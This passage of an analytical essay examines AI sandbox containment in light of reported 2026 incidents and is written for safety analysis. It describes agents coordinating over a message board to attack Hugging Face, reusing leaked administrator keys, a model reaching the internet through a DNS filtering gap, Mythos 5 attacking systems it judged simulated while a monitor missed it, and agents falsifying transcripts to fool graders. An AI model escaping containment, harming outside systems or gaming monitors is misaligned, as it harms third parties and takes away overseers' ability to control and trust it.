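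The finding about close resemblance matters most for containment, because after an incident it is natural to train models on something very like it. Anthropic has added simulations of the summer's attacks to its standard pre-release tests, and OpenAI is building exercises in stopping safely when a task is broken. If the training stays too close to the tests, scores could improve without much change in how models behave in an unfamiliar sandbox. Training can weaken the warning, but nobody yet knows by how much in situations developers did not foresee.

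### Trusting the model instead of the barrier

AISI had not told its agents to avoid attacking people over the internet. It explained in its report that, for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". Anyone who doubted the models' conduct would have added a sentence to the prompt, with almost no effort. The testers trusted the models to behave well, and their omission meets the test for complacency more clearly than anything known about Masada or Aqaba.

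They had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, AISI published a report of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But cheating on a test is very different from deceiving strangers. Trust was also not the only cause. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved.

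Good test results can lead to the same mistake. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In the later simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier tests were a fair assessment of other conditions, but they had never combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

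Owners may give a better-behaved model more freedom. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in April Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up in more dangerous places. If a model becomes a tenth as likely to attack on any given task, but its owners give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks, they should expect as many attacks as before.

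Good conduct is also not fully independent of the other layers. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. New monitors that Anthropic built to block escapes as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The same bad reasoning had led the model to attack and the older monitor to ignore the attack, which is a common-cause failure. But hiding a model's reasoning from monitors is not a general remedy, since the older monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

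## An attacker that can be copied, tested and stopped

A developer can run one trained model as thousands of agents at once. Each copy starts with everything the model has learned and needs only computing power, whereas Silva had to bring an army and its food and water into the desert. In July 2026 OpenAI owned the computing power and started the agents itself, and it could have started fewer.

### Copies that share what they find

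OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that month. Wijk and colleagues independently counted about 1,200 that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message.

These agents were a small minority, but together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Wijk and colleagues found that some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results would help the others.

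Sharing can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack needs three separate flaws, and each agent has a one in 100 chance of finding any particular one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of finding all three. If $n$ agents share everything, each flaw needs only one finder, so the group's chance of success is $(1-0.99^n)^3$.

| Number of agents | Chance that at least one succeeds, working separately | Chance of success if they share every discovery |
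|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,200 | 0.12% | Over 99.99% |

The last column is too pessimistic for the defender, because it is calculated as if every agent searched independently. Copies of one model tend to try the same approaches and overlook the same things. The agents in July also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another group's programs were blocking a queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause.

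The agents passed on bad judgement as well as discoveries. One agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and carried on.

An agent's discoveries can also outlast it. OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt its package service in early July, but the research agents that set up the next board came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents from a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

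Developers should therefore separate agents from one another as carefully as from the internet. In the example, keeping 1,200 agents apart cuts their chance of success from near certainty to about one in 800, with no change to the outer barrier.

### How long a safety margin lasts

A model's abilities can change within months while a sandbox stays as built. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, estimates that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

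Say that a barrier has a safety margin of $m$ if breaking it takes $m$ times the ability of the best current model. If that ability doubled every 3.6 months, the margin would halve in the same period, and it would last

$$3.6 \times \log_2(m) \text{ months.}$$

A fourfold margin would last 7.2 months and a tenfold margin about 12. Even a hundredfold margin would run out in about two years, because each doubling of the barrier's strength adds only 3.6 months.

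These figures illustrate how quickly a margin could erode, but they don't predict when any sandbox will fail. Time horizon doesn't measure the ability to escape, which may improve faster or more slowly than skill at software tasks. The doubling time can also change. At METR's 2025 estimate of about seven months, a fourfold margin would last 14 months. Finally, a 50% success rate is the wrong standard for a barrier that faces thousands of attempts, because the barrier would probably fail long before the average attempt had an even chance.

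*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures escape more directly, but its benchmark covers only known flaws. Within two months of publication, a newer model did too well on the benchmark for it to remain a useful measure.

The calculation assumes that nobody strengthens the barrier. If engineers doubled its strength every 7.2 months, half as fast as ability grew, a fourfold margin would last 14.4 months, and if they kept pace it would never run out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, so that safeguards improve as the models do. This could work, but the defending models would have to find and close nearly every flaw, because an attacking model may need only one.

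Some barriers don't have a margin that erodes in this way. A misconfigured network, like the one in Irregular's test environments, has no margin from the start. A machine with no route to the internet doesn't gain one when the model inside it improves, although a more capable model may be better at persuading a person to carry something out of it.

Ability also rises in steps as new models arrive, so developers should retest a barrier for each new model as well as at regular intervals. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking ability. It began requiring monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, not only in reinforcement learning and evaluations.

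### Rehearsing the escape

Before developers rely on a barrier, they can test it by putting a model inside and telling the model to get out. This is almost the same as rehearsing a siege with the army that will later attack, which no garrison could do.

Anthropic now asks the organisations that evaluate its unreleased models to begin by testing whether the model can escape its sandbox. The model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic wants this testing to be long too.

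OpenAI is building tools that use its models to continuously attack its barriers. Its technical report explains that a secure environment does not stay secure, because gaps open through human error or when several harmless-looking changes combine over days or weeks. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its rebuilt containment. The models' findings included ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed its most advanced training with stronger defences.

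A test gives developers evidence about the model and setup they tested, but much less about later ones. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, and during its August pause it attacked its research environments again to look for weaknesses. Even so, an internal research model reached the internet on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The testers may have missed the gap, or a later change may have opened it.

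Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as newer Claude models often did. This matters less in tests of ability, because an order to escape already makes the test obvious. The result would then be misleading only if the model held back on purpose. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of conduct, where the testers want to know whether the model will try to escape without being told to.

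### Pausing a model and locking it away

Developers can also stop a model and return it to an earlier state. In February Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy that had not yet learned the behaviour, and changed the exercises so the model would not learn it again.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and no copy can run without them. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every use of the model and its close relatives had been shut down. It later moved their weights to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. Models are easy to copy, which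 makes them harder to lock away, because somebody has to find every copy. Control Room, a product OpenAI announced in November, may help, since OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes it as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

Since August, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, so if staff had also had this rule and followed it, the run would have stopped about a day before the agents broke in.

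OpenAI aims to send an alert within half an hour of the first sign of trouble. With the thirty minutes that follow, an hour may pass before the pause.

The rule's main advantage is that it stops the activity when staff are unsure. Escapes are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 includes an escape, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of escapes but flags 1 per cent of harmless runs. Over 10,000 runs, staff will see about 101 alerts, of which about one is real. After a hundred false alarms, they may well dismiss the next alert too. Anthropic similarly found that some of its training environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about them.

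On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let the run continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

The September escape happened after OpenAI had introduced this rule. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown that should have ended the run failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked, in which case a safeguard meant to make people respond faster gave them a reason not to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) notes that US lawmakers were pressing for AI kill switches at the time.

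OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Another mechanism halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is about 250 times faster than the manual stop in September, but it doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

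Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It also says that agents were mostly trying to fool the automated graders, and that there was little sign of attempts to fool people.

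Another risk is that a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it during training may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding misconduct. Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid creating this incentive.

### What stricter isolation costs

Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. AISI gave its models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model that can't look anything up may seem less dangerous than it is. Sealed replicas may also make a model more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

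Many tests need less realism than this objection suggests. ExploitGym, for example, needs only the flawed software and some programming tools, which developers can supply without a live connection. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world". Anthropic also runs hacking tests without internet access by default, but it accepts that some need it. In those cases it plans to work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. That seems a reasonable condition, because without isolation, containment depends more on monitoring and the ability to stop a run.

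The stronger objection is that these safeguards slow research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. If a company with a fixed supply of computing power monitored everything its models did, it would get about a sixth less work from them. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July attack, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

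The wish to avoid delay may help explain why OpenAI lacked some safeguards in July. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who had told executives months earlier that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The employees said executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and that the company added no safeguards.

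If this account is right, it weakens the case that complacency explains the missing monitors. The executives may have knowingly accepted a risk to meet a deadline, without believing the sandbox was secure. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because people who expect a sandbox to hold will find it easier to put a deadline first.

Going without safeguards also slowed research. OpenAI had already faced delays after the Hugging Face attack. After the September escape, it suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and planned a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. These delays don't prove that earlier precautions would have saved time overall, but any estimate of how much isolation slows research should account for the interruptions that can happen without it.

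A company that puts safety before speed on its own may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between this choice, which a developer can make by itself, and slowing the whole industry, which it says requires coordination with governments and some means of verification.

### Whether more layers make people careless

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's response, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, is to combine sandboxes with monitoring, alignment and safeguards that block harmful actions. OpenAI warns in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

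Developers who follow this advice no longer think any one layer is unbreakable, but they may come to think the combination is. Each team may also take less care over its own layer because it expects another to catch whatever gets through. People with a computer aid did much the same in the flight simulator, where they stopped checking their instruments.

Suppose that one carefully maintained layer misses 1 per cent of attacks. If a second layer makes both teams careless, so that each layer now misses 10 per cent, the two together still miss

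$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1 per cent, even if they fail independently, and the company has paid for an extra layer without becoming safer. If each misses 20 per cent, the pair misses 4 per cent and is four times worse than the single good layer. Four independent layers that each miss 20 per cent would miss only 0.16 per cent, however, so carelessness has to be severe, or the layers have to share a fault, before adding many of them does harm.

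Developers can limit this effect by testing each layer as if the others had already failed. They could let a model under test past the sandbox wall into a second closed environment and see whether the monitors notice. They could also test the automatic shutdown regularly by triggering it, as building managers do with fire alarms. Regular tests might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's shutdown before September.

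A written safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could also help. Regulators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It admits that a safety case for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has studied. People could come to trust the safety case itself without checking it, but this would be less likely if it gave the date of each layer's last test and the model that the testers used.
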